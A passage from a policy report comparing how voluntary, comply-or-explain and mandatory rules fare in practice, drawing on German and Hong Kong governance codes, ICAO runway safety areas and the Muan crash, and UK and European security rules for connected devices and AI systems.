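Little is known about how many German companies follow the suggestions. The code used to encourage companies to comment on them voluntarily, but Strenger and colleagues found that about five of the 76 companies they studied (7%) did so. In 2025, only two of the 38 DAX companies, Fresenius and Henkel, reported on the suggestions, and both declared that they followed all six.

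Companies that follow a suggestion have more reason to mention it than companies that don't, so we can infer little about the other 36 from the two reports. Adoption could be very low or nearly universal. Silence is weak evidence that companies ignore a suggestion. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger say that one of the suggestions, dialogue between investors and the chair of the supervisory board, is now common practice in large companies.

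However, the old encouragement to comment was itself a recommended practice, and outsiders could see exactly who followed it. Its adoption was only 7%, even though writing a paragraph takes little effort. Companies may be more likely to adopt practices that benefit them more obviously.

*The German Corporate Governance Code* (v. Werder, Talaulicar and Kolat, 2006) fills part of the gap by surveying companies listed in Frankfurt about both recommendations and suggestions. The survey found high conformity overall, but also some standards that most of the companies rejected. It is two decades old and measures only the compliance that companies declare.

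The lack of data matters because drafters may want to try a practice out as a suggestion before making it comply-or-explain. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger describe the suggestions as a possible "testing ground" of this kind, but the commission can't learn much from a test if nobody collects the results. For example, under one disputed suggestion, a company that receives a takeover offer should call a special shareholder meeting. The commission wants to delete it, and Heuking agrees that the deadlines in takeover law make such meetings impractical. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger want to raise it to comply-or-explain, arguing that virtual meetings have made it cheaper and quicker to carry out. Explanations from companies that had skipped the meeting would have helped to settle the dispute.

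### Why audit committees became mandatory

An audit committee is the part of the supervisory board that oversees the company's accounts and its auditors. The German code used to cover audit committees through comply-or-explain. In the 2017 declarations, the provision on them was one of seven that fewer than 90% of the 76 large companies complied with. The provision covered more than having a committee, so a company could have one and still not comply.

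After the fraud at Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020, Germany passed a law in 2021 that made audit committees mandatory and required them to have at least one member with expertise in accounting and another with expertise in auditing. Investors can weigh a company's reasons for an unusual pay scheme. But they judge a company largely by its accounts, so its explanation for having no audit committee is of little use to them if the accounts are false.

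Other countries also require audit committees more often than nomination committees, which look for new board members. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger cite OECD figures for 52 jurisdictions, of which 86.5% require an audit committee and the rest recommend one, while 23.1% require a nomination committee. Germany recommends nomination committees on a comply-or-explain basis, and 71% of General Standard companies reject that provision.

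The German reform made a practice more binding in response to a disaster, without waiting for evidence from compliance rates. It ensures that companies have an audit committee, but having one doesn't mean the committee will detect fraud. The reform also limits the effect of departing from the code. Among General Standard companies, 29% reject the code's more detailed description of the accounting knowledge an audit committee needs, but the statutory requirement for expertise still applies to them.

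### Moving practices down a level

In August 2026 the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code proposed cutting the code back. *German Corporate Governance Code 2026* (2026) would remove all or part of 13 of the 66 recommendations and suggestions and turn two recommendations into suggestions. The commission planned to adopt the new version in the autumn.

Age limits for managers and for supervisory board members are the two practices that would become suggestions. Currently, 5% of DAX companies and 51% of General Standard companies reject an age limit for managers. Once the limit is only a suggestion, researchers probably won't be able to tell whether the change led companies to drop it.

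Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger object that the draft narrows several provisions that no DAX company departed from, while leaving the substance of most unpopular ones unchanged. The draft fits the record of smaller companies better. Across all 337 companies, age limits and the early deadlines for financial reports account for six of the nine most rejected items, and the commission would demote the age limits and delete the deadlines. The Frankfurt School (2026) argued in its response to the consultation that the code should be judged by whether it still works as a reference for good governance, not by its length.

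### Hong Kong's levels

Hong Kong's stock exchange, a subsidiary of Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), writes the code as part of its Listing Rules. Mandatory disclosure requirements oblige a company to publish certain facts. "Code provisions" are comply-or-explain, and a company that departs from one without explaining breaches the Listing Rules. "Recommended best practices" are voluntary.

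A mandatory disclosure requirement doesn't compel a company to adopt the practice it must report on. Since 2016 a company has had to state whether it has an internal audit function, meaning people who check its controls on the board's behalf, but it may say that it has none. The exchange uses separate listing rules to compel conduct, such as the one requiring at least three independent non-executive directors.

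### Internal controls before and after 2016

Hong Kong is a rare case in which a set of practices moved from recommended to comply-or-explain on a known date, with figures from before and after the change. HKEX's *Consultation Paper on Risk Management and Internal Control* (2014) described the earlier rules, under which boards had to review their internal controls every year or explain why they hadn't, but the details of the review were only recommended disclosures. Critics questioned the value of knowing that a review had happened without knowing what it covered. The exchange also thought that companies might not take seriously the list of matters to review, because a recommended practice "lacks authority".

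It proposed raising three practices to comply-or-explain: considering that list of matters, disclosing how the company manages its risks, and having an internal audit function. HKEX's *Consultation Conclusions on Risk Management and Internal Control* (2014) reports broad support among the 57 responses. Opponents worried about the cost to small companies. The exchange adopted the changes for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2016.

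It dropped a related proposal to require companies to disclose the audit committee's significant views. Most respondents had reservations, because committee members might then speak less freely to the rest of the board.

The figures for the years after the change come from the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong's *Analysis of Corporate Governance Practice Disclosure* (2018).

| Measure | 2012 reports | 2016 reports | 2017/18 reports |
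|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function (raised in 2016) | 51% disclosed having one | 97% declared compliance | 99% declared compliance |
| Recommended practices in general | 2.2% disclosed whether they complied | 8% disclosed compliance | 11% disclosed compliance |

For the other two practices, declared compliance rounded to 100% in the first year. HKEX's *Publication of Exchange's Report on Listed Issuers' Corporate Governance Practices* (2017), which covered 1,428 companies, called the internal-control provisions the most notable improvement.

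Probably fewer than 46% of companies set up an internal audit function because of the change. The 2012 figure counts only companies that chose to mention theirs, and the exchange thought it was probably too low. If 80% of companies had one in 2012, the gain would be at most 17 percentage points. The later figure may also be too high because of how the provision is worded. A company without an internal audit function should review every year whether it needs one and disclose why it has none, and a company that did this could reasonably say that it complied. Hiring an outside firm to do the work also counts as complying.

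The exchange also chose practices that were likely to succeed. It took the 51% as a sign that companies were ready, since they otherwise disclosed almost nothing about recommended practices. Adoption might not have risen so fast for a practice that few companies already followed.

Even so, the change probably had a real effect. Practices that stayed recommended reached a disclosed compliance rate of only 11% over the same years, so companies were not generally rushing to report on everything. Moving a practice up a level clearly made companies disclose whether they followed it. It probably also led some to set up or hire an internal audit function, but the figures can't show how many.

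### Checked and declared compliance

Oddly, the 2018 analysis also found that companies did worse on the mandatory disclosures than on most comply-or-explain provisions. Of 400 randomly selected companies, only 67% made all the required disclosures about their board, 72% about their auditor's fees and 82% about shareholders' rights. Meanwhile, 94% declared that they complied with at least 75 of the 78 comply-or-explain provisions.

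The exchange based the comply-or-explain figures on what companies declared, but for the mandatory disclosures it read the reports and marked a company as non-compliant if any part was missing. Some companies wrote that their directors had taken part in training but didn't say what each director had done. Others left out what they had paid their auditor for non-audit work. The exchange thought many of these omissions were accidental. If it had checked the comply-or-explain provisions as strictly, some of those rates would probably have been lower.

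Board diversity is a small example of this. Declared compliance with the provision on having a diversity policy rounded to 100%, but a few companies that said they had a policy failed to disclose it, and the exchange contacted them individually. In 2019 it made having and disclosing a policy mandatory. HKEX's *Exchange Publishes its Latest Review of Issuers' Corporate Governance Practices* (2020) found that almost all of the 400 companies sampled for that year disclosed one.

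### Provisions that are hard to adopt and easy to declare

In the 2020 review, 41% of companies complied with all 78 provisions, up from 34% in 2016. Only 64% had separated the roles of chairman and chief executive, compared with 63% in 2016. All the other provisions had compliance rates above 90%.

Comply-or-explain has thus done little in recent years to separate these roles in Hong Kong, although nearly all large British companies declared them separate in 2006. Many Hong Kong companies have a controlling shareholder, who may want to hold both posts or see no need for a separate check on the chief executive. In the 2018 analysis, 61% of the companies that departed from the provision said having one person in both roles provided strong and consistent leadership or better long-term planning.

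The exchange somewhat improved the explanations. In 2015 it asked companies that combined the roles to say how they kept the chief executive's power in check. By 2018 just over half of such companies addressed the question, though a few simply asserted that the balance of power was fine. The compliance rate didn't change, so better explanations don't necessarily lead to more adoption.

By contrast, HKEX's *Exchange Publishes its Latest Review of Issuers' Corporate Governance Practices* (2023) found that all 400 sampled companies declared first-year compliance with a provision on corporate culture introduced in 2022. HKEX added that a comprehensive disclosure should explain how a company puts its culture into practice and how this supports its long-term goals. Few boards would admit to having no suitable culture, and an outsider would find it hard to disprove their claim to have one. Perfect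 compliance with such a provision is therefore much weaker evidence of change than 64% compliance with one that anybody can check.

The same review reports some changes that outsiders can count. The exchange had banned single-gender boards and given existing companies until the end of 2024 to comply. More than a year before the deadline, the share of such boards had fallen to about 21%. The number of boards on which every independent director had served more than nine years fell by two-thirds after the exchange revised the code in 2022.

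The exchange later decided to set a binding limit on long service as well. Under HKEX's *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024), directors who have served nine years or more may not make up a majority of a company's independent directors after its first annual meeting held from July 2028 onward. Three years later, no independent director may have served that long. The exchange first proposed a three-year transition but doubled it to six.

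### Board performance reviews and lead independent directors

The exchange has since raised another recommended practice to "comply or explain". For financial years starting on or after 1 July 2025, a board should review its own performance at least every two years or explain why it hasn't. In the consultation, 73% of respondents supported the change. Opponents cited the cost to smaller companies and feared that publishing the findings could reveal confidential plans.

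There is no good baseline for this practice, because the 11% disclosure rate in 2017/18 covers recommended practices in general. Results will also take time. The first financial years under the new provision ended in June 2026, and companies whose financial year is the calendar year will first report on it in 2027. A review is due only every two years, so some companies could comply without having held one by then.

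The new provision should at least produce more informative disclosures than the one on culture. According to Charltons' *Summary of HKEX Corporate Governance Consultation Conclusions Effective 1 July 2025*, a company must say who conducted the review, what it covered, what it found and what the company will do in response. If an outside firm conducted it, the company must also disclose any ties that firm has to the company or its directors. Boards may still conduct the review themselves, so a reader will often depend on the board's account of its weaknesses.

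In the same consultation, the exchange also proposed a comply-or-explain provision for companies without an independent chair to name a lead independent director whom shareholders could approach. Only 59% of respondents agreed. Companies and investors had different ideas of what the role was for, so the exchange moved the provision down a level, to recommended practice, to give them time to work this out. It also made it mandatory for companies to disclose how their boards had engaged with shareholders.

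The exchange says it will monitor how many companies appoint a lead independent director and may later raise the practice to comply-or-explain. These appointments should be easier to track than most recommended practices, because the exchange expects companies to name any lead independent director in their published list of directors.

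## Runway safety areas: a required minimum and a recommended length

Shareholders who accept a company's bad explanation lose their own money. Airline passengers bear the risk of a badly designed airport, but few look up which safety rules it meets. International aviation relies on governments to check that airports meet the rules.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that sets technical rules for its 193 member states under a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. It can't fine an airport, and its rules bind airports only through national law. A rule can therefore fail if a government doesn't adopt it, or adopts it but doesn't enforce it.

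ICAO has two levels of rules, Standards and Recommended Practices. It defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flights, and states commit to following it. A Recommended Practice is a specification whose uniform application is desirable, and states commit to trying to follow it.

Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a Standard must immediately notify ICAO of how its practice differs, and ICAO then informs the other states. For Recommended Practices, ICAO only invites states to report differences that are important for safety. States must also publish their significant differences in an official handbook for pilots and airlines.

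For a government, a Standard therefore works much like a comply-or-explain provision, except that Article 38 requires the government to report any difference from the Standard but not to give reasons for it. The same Standard becomes mandatory for an airport if national law requires the airport to meet it.

### Ninety metres and 240 metres

A runway end safety area is cleared ground that limits the damage when an aircraft lands short of the runway or overruns it. In May 2008, five people died when an Airbus A320 overran a short runway with a tiny safety area in Tegucigalpa, Honduras.

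Annex 14 to the convention, which contains ICAO's rules on airport design, includes a Standard requiring a safety area of at least 90 metres. For runways of 1,200 metres or longer, a Recommended Practice advises at least 240 metres "as far as practicable". Both distances start at the end of the runway strip, a margin that normally extends 60 metres past the runway. The required area therefore ends 150 metres beyond the runway, and the recommended area ends at 300 metres.

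The safety area was only a recommendation until 1999, when, according to Lacagnina's *Margin for Error* (2008), ICAO made it a requirement and introduced the 240-metre recommendation. The cover sheet of ICAO's *Annex 14. Vol 1. Edition 3. Amendment 4* (2001) says that edition became applicable on 4 November 1999. Like Hong Kong's stock exchange with internal controls, ICAO moved an existing practice up a level, but it also set a more ambitious recommendation above the new minimum.

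Having two distances makes sense because many runways end near a road, a hillside or the sea. A 240-metre Standard would have required expensive work at these airports or produced many notified differences. Some airports with too little room install a bed of material that crushes under an aircraft's wheels and slows it down. At Boston's Logan airport, a 58-metre bed gives some protection between the end of one runway and a steep drop into the harbour.

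The United States went further than the ICAO minimum, with design requirements that call for a safety area normally reaching about 300 metres beyond the runway, equivalent to ICAO's recommended length plus the strip. Many other regulators have been less demanding. According to the reference article *Runway End Safety Area (RESA)*, they set a period for adopting the Standard and for carefully considering the Recommended Practices, but an airport can consider a longer area without building one.

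### What notifications and audits reveal

ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors work through a list of questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily. The score measures how well a government can supervise aviation, so it doesn't give the share of runways that meet the required minimum or the recommended length.

ICAO's audits suggest that the record of notified differences is far from complete. In its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. About 80% had difficulty identifying and publishing the significant ones, and 43% had used ICAO's electronic filing system. A state that has notified no difference from a Standard may therefore comply fully or may never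 have checked whether it does.

Earlier slides on Annex 9, which covers border formalities, describe the same problem. ICAO received fewer than 50 responses to its letters about amendments and did not know whether many states had implemented most of that annex's provisions. These figures may not apply to airport design, but the duty to notify is the same.

British companies that hide departures from their governance code usually know about them, but governments often have trouble identifying their own. ICAO attributes many of the gaps in disclosure to a shortage of qualified staff, complicated provisions and the difficulty of judging how far national practice complies. A duty to disclose departures is of limited use if the organisation can't identify them.

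ICAO reports that 57% of states "have not yet regulated or ensured" that airports provide runway safety areas. The figure combines states that have no rule with states that have a rule but haven't ensured its implementation, so it doesn't show how many airports lack a safety area. Even so, it is a poor result for a practice that became a Standard a quarter of a century earlier.

Enforcement is weak too. Among the audited states, 63% had not given their airport regulators enough staff, and almost 60% had no working process for taking action when an airport failed to fix a known deficiency within a reasonable time. More than 70% lacked guidance and a working process for the risk studies that airports use to justify exemptions, so regulators in these states may have no proper way to judge an airport's reasons for departing from a rule.

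The audits seem to have helped somewhat. The average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores rose in 50 cases by an average of 21 points and fell in 39 cases by an average of 15. ICAO sees the net gain of about 5 points as a sign that its audits work, but the many declines suggest that a government can lose its ability to supervise airports after passing an audit.

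### The crash at Muan

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 was landing at Muan International Airport in South Korea. According to Reuters' *South Korea auditor finds cost-cutting, faulty approvals at Jeju Air crash site* (2026), the aircraft struck birds, landed on its belly, overran the runway and hit a concrete support for a localiser, an antenna that helps pilots line up with the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board.

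ICAO (2026) lists South Korea's audit score for oversight of airports as 98.25%, the second highest in the Asia-Pacific region, against a world average of 65.30%. The score dates from an audit in May 2008, the year after Muan opened, and ICAO scheduled the next audit for 2 to 15 December 2026. South Korea therefore held an almost perfect score for years while there was a concrete obstacle near the end of Muan's runway.

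The dispute about that obstacle depends on where the measurement starts. The Transport Ministry said the localiser was about 260 metres from the end of the runway, according to The Korea Times' *Blame mounts over concrete structure at Muan airport for amplifying crash impact* (2025). The table adds or subtracts the 60-metre strip to make this figure comparable with the other distances.

| Point | Distance from the end of the strip | Distance from the end of the runway |
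|---|---|---|
| End of the required minimum area | 90 m | 150 m |
| End of Muan's safety area | 199 m | 259 m |
| Localiser and its concrete support | about 200 m | about 260 m |
| End of the recommended area | 240 m | 300 m |

### Which rule applied to the structure

The ministry at first defended the airport. Asia Business Daily quoted it as saying that international standards required a safety area of 90 metres and recommended 240, and that Muan's was 199. Korean guidelines required obstacles on airport land to have breakable supports, but the ministry argued that this applied only inside the safety area and certain other zones, and so not to the localiser, which stood just outside the safety area.

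*A Research on Runway End Safety Area at Airport* (Yoon and Park, 2025) traces this argument to two paragraphs of the same article in the guidelines. One requires breakable supports for all equipment that counts as an obstacle. The ministry read the other as limiting this requirement to particular zones.

If the ministry had been right, a shorter safety area would have reduced the space in which obstacles had to be breakable. A 240-metre area at Muan would have included the localiser, which would then have had to be breakable. Falling short of the recommended length would therefore also have exempted an airport from part of a mandatory rule.

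However, another Korean rule applied whatever the length of the safety area. It required navigation equipment within 240 metres of the end of the strip to be breakable and as low as possible. According to Avioradar's *South Korea admits safety lapse at Muan Airport*, the rule was adopted in 2003 and became fully enforceable in 2010. It covered the localiser, which was about 200 metres from the end of the strip.

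The ministry eventually conceded to the National Assembly that the concrete mound had failed to meet the breakability rule and that the passengers would probably have survived without it (Nelson, 2026, *South Korea admits concrete mound in Jeju Air crash was unsafe*).

The ministry admitted that a rigid structure broke a binding rule, so this finding doesn't show that making 240 metres a recommendation caused the deaths. A mandatory 240-metre safety area might have led someone to remove the concrete, since even the ministry's narrow reading would then have covered it. But officials had already failed to enforce one binding rule against the structure, and they could have failed to enforce this one too.

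### What auditors and police found

South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection reported in March 2026 that the ministry had cut construction costs and approved improper airport safety structures for more than two decades, according to Reuters.

The auditor also explained why the concrete was there. Muan's runway and safety area sloped more steeply than those at Incheon, the country's main airport, and a localiser has to sit higher than the highest point of the runway. The Edge Singapore reports that the consortium in charge initially planned a collapsible structure. But levelling the ground seemed too expensive, and by the time the airport opened in 2007, it had a concrete wall to raise the antenna. The ministry was responsible both for holding down costs and for approving the result, so nobody independent of the project had to approve the design.

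According to *Muan Airport fails to meet safety regulations on localizer setup*, the airport's operator had noted in its operations manual that the distances at the two ends of the runway, 202 and 199 metres, did not meet the recommended 240. Under a company code, this would count as a disclosed departure. Evidently, no one with power over the airport responded by asking what stood at the end of the 199 metres.

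Police also investigated the ministry's first statements and, in August 2026, referred seven officials to prosecutors on suspicion of producing false official documents. According to Kim (2026), in *경찰, '무안공항 여객기 참사' 국토부 공무원 7명 송치…허위자료 작성 혐의*, the officials sent 479 journalists press material stating that the localiser complied with the rules. Police believe the officials knew it didn't and left out unfavourable provisions. Police also found an internal document, written about a week later, that proposed looking for reasons the concrete was unavoidable and, if there were none, admitting illegality at a suitable time.

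These are allegations. Lim (2026) reports in *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* that police found no message or recording in which anyone ordered the omission, and no sign that the minister or vice-minister was directly involved. If prosecutors prove the case, it will be an example of the body responsible for checking compliance falsely declaring it.

A separate criminal investigation into the causes of the crash had 74 suspects by August 2026. Police were then still waiting for the accident investigation board's results on technical questions. The board's findings could change how much blame falls on the airport, the airline, the aircraft or the crew.

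Accident reports often take a long time to appear. Governments publish final reports for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules, according to an IATA (airline association) executive cited in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026). Without these reports, it is hard to know how often a longer safety area or a breakable support would have saved lives. For a rough idea of the risk, IATA's own analysis found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025 and that rigid obstacles near runways made several otherwise survivable events worse, as summarised in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

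### What Korea changed

The ministry inspected 15 airfields after the crash. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the ministry decided to extend the safety areas to 240 metres at nine airports or make the localiser supports there easily breakable. Either change would reduce the danger, but only the extension would bring an airport up to the recommended length. The options for the supports included burying the foundations and using lightweight steel, according to Asia Business Daily's *Removing Airport Mounds and Introducing Special Braking Facilities*. Edaily's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026) reports that the government announced a dedicated airport safety unit in November 2026.

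The list of nine airports is the closest thing to an adoption figure for Korea, but it is imperfect because it combines short safety areas with unsafe supports. ICAO's audits cover governments' rules and procedures, so they can't provide a worldwide count of runways whose safety areas reach 240 metres.

Muan's safety area was more than twice the required length, so it wasn't simply built to the minimum. But the ministry could cite the minimum when asked why the airport fell short of 240 metres, and a designer under pressure to save money could do the same. In this way a minimum can become the design target even when a longer distance appears in the next paragraph of the rulebook. The American requirement suggests that a recommended length can become normal practice if a national regulator adopts it and has the means to enforce it. The recommendation had been in Annex 14 for 25 years when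 the Korean ministry ordered the work at the nine airports.

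## Security of connected devices and AI systems: which voluntary rules became law

The 240-metre runway safety area was still only a recommendation after 25 years. The UK government moved faster on security rules for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. It published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in October 2018, and parts of three of them became law on 29 April 2024. Every year since 2018, researchers have counted how many manufacturers follow one of these three guidelines, so there are figures from before and after the law took effect.

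Manufacturers had little commercial reason to follow the code, partly because an insecure device can harm people who never bought it. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of devices, many with factory-set passwords, and used them to knock websites offline. Buyers also tend to assume that someone has already dealt with security. In a survey of 6,482 consumers reported in the digital ministry's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (DCMS, 2019), 72% of those who did not rank security among their four main concerns when buying a device expected it to be built in.

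The government launched this consultation on a law in May 2019, seven months after publishing the code, so manufacturers had little time under a purely voluntary code before they knew that a law might follow. In 2021 ministers told the UK Parliament that poor security practices were still common.

### Choosing three of the thirteen guidelines

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations require manufacturers to:

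- avoid universal or easily guessable default passwords;
- publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when people who report one will get an acknowledgement and updates;
- state the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates.

DCMS considered making all 13 guidelines mandatory but thought this would be a heavy burden, especially for small manufacturers, and could discourage innovation. It preferred these three partly because they are easier to test, since a product either meets them or doesn't. It also expected them to protect people from many of the most significant risks, including attacks like Mirai.

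Government slides titled *PSTI (Product Security) regime* quote the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, as saying that the other guidelines "would make minimal difference" if people can't easily report flaws and users don't know whether their device still gets updates.

A reporting channel is of little use if the manufacturer ignores the reports. The Act requires manufacturers to say when they will reply, but it sets no deadline for fixing the flaw. It also sets no minimum support period, so a company can comply by announcing a short one. Ease of checking probably mattered most for the two of the three duties that require publishing information. An inspector can look at a website in minutes, whereas deciding whether a company fixed a flaw quickly enough takes technical judgement.

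The government found it easier to estimate the costs than the benefits. The impact assessment in DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021) put the net cost to business at £23.9 million a year and the overall net benefit to society at £6.8 billion. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's independent review of the assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), the government had by then replaced the quantified benefits with a break-even analysis, which estimates how much harm the rules would have to prevent to cover their cost. The committee considered this more robust. The choice of the three duties therefore rested largely on expert judgement, without a reliable estimate of how many attacks they would stop.

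Manufacturers assess their own compliance and issue a statement of compliance. In the UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021), ministers planned a power to require independent assessment for some product categories but did not intend to use it at first. They also wanted to be able to add security requirements through regulations, without a new Act. DCMS had said in 2019 that it would add guidelines "in small steps", but the law still rests on the original three guidelines, as the UK government's *Regulations* page shows.

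### How the European standard records reasons

ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed the British code into a technical specification in 2019 and then into a European standard, EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020). The standard has 33 requirements, worded with "shall", and 35 recommendations, worded with "should". The three British duties correspond to only four of the 33 requirements, two of which cover passwords.

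A form at the back of the standard lists the provisions and marks each one M for mandatory or R for recommended. A C means the provision applies only under some condition, for example if the device has an update mechanism. The manufacturer enters whether the device meets the provision (Y), does not meet it (N) or falls outside the condition (N/A), and adds details. The maker of an imaginary battery-powered window sensor might fill in three rows like this.

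| Provision | Status | Support | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for receiving flaw reports | M | Y | The policy and a contact address are on the company's website. |
| Update software automatically | R C | N | Automatic updates would drain the battery, so the user starts them from an app. |
| Examine the data that the device sends back for signs of security problems | R C | N/A | The device sends back no such data. |

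One of the 33 requirements is to record a justification for every recommendation that the device doesn't meet or that doesn't apply to it. This resembles comply-or-explain, except that the manufacturer doesn't have to publish its reasons. In ETSI's examples, one company puts the completed form on its website and another keeps it for internal use until an outside assessor asks for it. In the second case, customers and security researchers can't see the reasons, but the assessor probably has the technical knowledge to judge them, unlike many investors who read explanations in governance reports.

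ETSI expected future editions of its standard to turn some recommendations into requirements as devices became more secure. The current edition is *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024). ETSI's slides on a draft revision of the underlying specification describe clarifications to the security provisions but no major technical changes. Both ETSI and the British government said they would gradually tighten their rules, but neither seems to have gone far. Hong Kong's stock exchange, by contrast, has repeatedly moved practices to a more binding level.

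### Flaw-reporting policies before and after the law

The longest record of adoption comes from the IoT (Internet of Things) Security Foundation, an industry body that surveys manufacturers of connected devices every year. For the latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked whether the manufacturers of popular products sold by retailers around the world gave security researchers a way to report flaws.

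| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | UK publishes its voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | UK consults on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI publishes EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | UK confirms that it will legislate |
| 2022 | 27.1% | UK passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Researchers greatly expand the sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% (163 of 458) | UK duties take effect in April |
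| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) | First full year after the duties took effect |

The increase in 2024 was the largest in the series, which suggests that the law worked, but the size of its apparent effect depends on which forecast is used for comparison. In their 2022 edition, the researchers extrapolated the existing trend and predicted just under 40% for 2025, almost exactly what happened, so by that comparison the law made hardly any difference. After they expanded the sample in 2023, their forecast for 2025 fell below 35%, and actual adoption was at least five points higher. Neither forecast shows what would have happened without a law, because companies had known since 2019 that one might be coming.

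The content of the policies is better evidence. The Act requires a company to say when it will acknowledge a report and provide updates, and the researchers check separately for timelines. The share of manufacturers with both a policy and timelines more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Among manufacturers with any way to report flaws, the share that gave timelines rose from under half in 2023 to about 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. A change in the sample is less likely to explain this second increase, since it covers only companies that already had a policy.

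A "shall" provision in EN 303 645 had called for the same timelines since 2020, but many companies apparently added them only when a law required them. Some of the new policies mention the Act by name, and others appear in the legal compliance section of the company's website.

The survey doesn't measure compliance with British law, because the sample is worldwide and some of the companies may not sell in Britain. Manufacturers added to the sample in 2025 also lowered the average, since only 16 of those 68 had a policy (24%), compared with 183 of the 423 already in the sample (43%).

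DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a government survey from just before the duties took effect, shows how hard compliance is to measure. Researchers identified 394 manufacturers but persuaded only 33 to take part. Some were reluctant because they feared the consequences of revealing that they did not comply. Of the 33, 19 (58%) said that they already met the reporting requirement for all their products. The researchers also looked for public evidence of this from 70 companies and found it for only 24 (34%). Self-reports probably overstated compliance, but the two groups differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone made a false claim.

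### Other explanations for the increase

Panesar and colleagues also looked at the most popular device manufacturers stocked by particular shops and calculated how many had a policy.

| Location of the shops | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

Britain had the highest rate in both years, but the largest increase by far was in the United States, where the British law does not apply. The law may still have contributed, because a manufacturer that sells the same camera in many countries can easily use one reporting policy everywhere. Companies were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which had some basic requirements due to apply in 2026, and Australia published its own rules in 2025.

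Part of the American increase may come from a change in method. The researchers sampled 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and the most popular brands are probably more likely to have a policy. For most of the British shops, they sampled 15 manufacturers in both years, so the British increase is more reliable.

Customers can also lead companies to adopt policies. Of 48 companies that make connected devices for businesses, 44 had a policy, although the Act covers consumer products. Business customers often have security staff who can ask a supplier how it handles flaws. But the researchers selected these companies separately and not at random, so the comparison with consumer brands is only suggestive.

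Large brands were also more likely than small ones to provide a security contact. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular connected devices and found that 28% had no easily discoverable security contact, a much smaller share than in the worldwide sample. Panesar and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining problem lies with the many small manufacturers that sell few devices each. They found a vehicle tracker at Walmart with no brand name, which leaves a regulator or researcher with nobody to contact.

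### Policies on paper

A published policy doesn't guarantee that a company will handle reports well. Tefal's product manuals linked to its policy, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. The security contact file for Life360, a tracking company, had expired almost three years earlier.

In an older and more worrying case, from 2018, a researcher found that a City of York Council app exposed other users' personal data, and reported it through the council's own procedure. The council announced a data breach and reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence. The council later called the researcher's report "well intentioned". Because the council had a reporting procedure, a survey that counts policies would have recorded York as a success.

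### Enforcement so far

The maximum penalty under the Act is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues, according to DSIT. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the Act and announced a risk-based approach in January 2024, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024).

There is little public sign of formal enforcement. OPSS's published list for October 2025 to March 2026 includes action over a network cable, fire doors, children's toys and foaming soap, but none under the 2022 Act. The regulator may still have acted informally, since the government had planned for it to try voluntary measures before formal sanctions.

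The regulator probably had cases to pursue. More than a year after the duties took effect, the researchers found no reporting policy for 6 of the 15 popular manufacturers they checked on Amazon UK. All 15 they checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one. Retailers also have duties under the Act, and an established chain can refuse to stock a brand that doesn't comply, but a marketplace with thousands of sellers is harder to police. The difference suggests that shops may have done more than fines to spread reporting policies, although well-known chains also tend to stock well-known brands.

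### The same design for AI

The British government has followed a similar path for AI security but has not yet made a law. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code that a standards organisation would develop into a global standard. The government published the code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), in January and submitted it to ETSI. ETSI issued a technical specification in April and adopted the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December.

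The standard protects AI systems from attackers, such as those who tamper with training data or steal a model, but it doesn't cover most of the dangers a capable model might itself create. It applies to all kinds of AI system, from a small company's chatbot to a frontier model, except those that academics build only for research.

Of the document's 72 numbered provisions, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both. Two of the "shall" provisions require developers to publish a policy for receiving flaw reports and to release cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that others can check that model components are authentic. Two of the "should" provisions recommend that developers log changes to system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and test a major update as if it were a new model.

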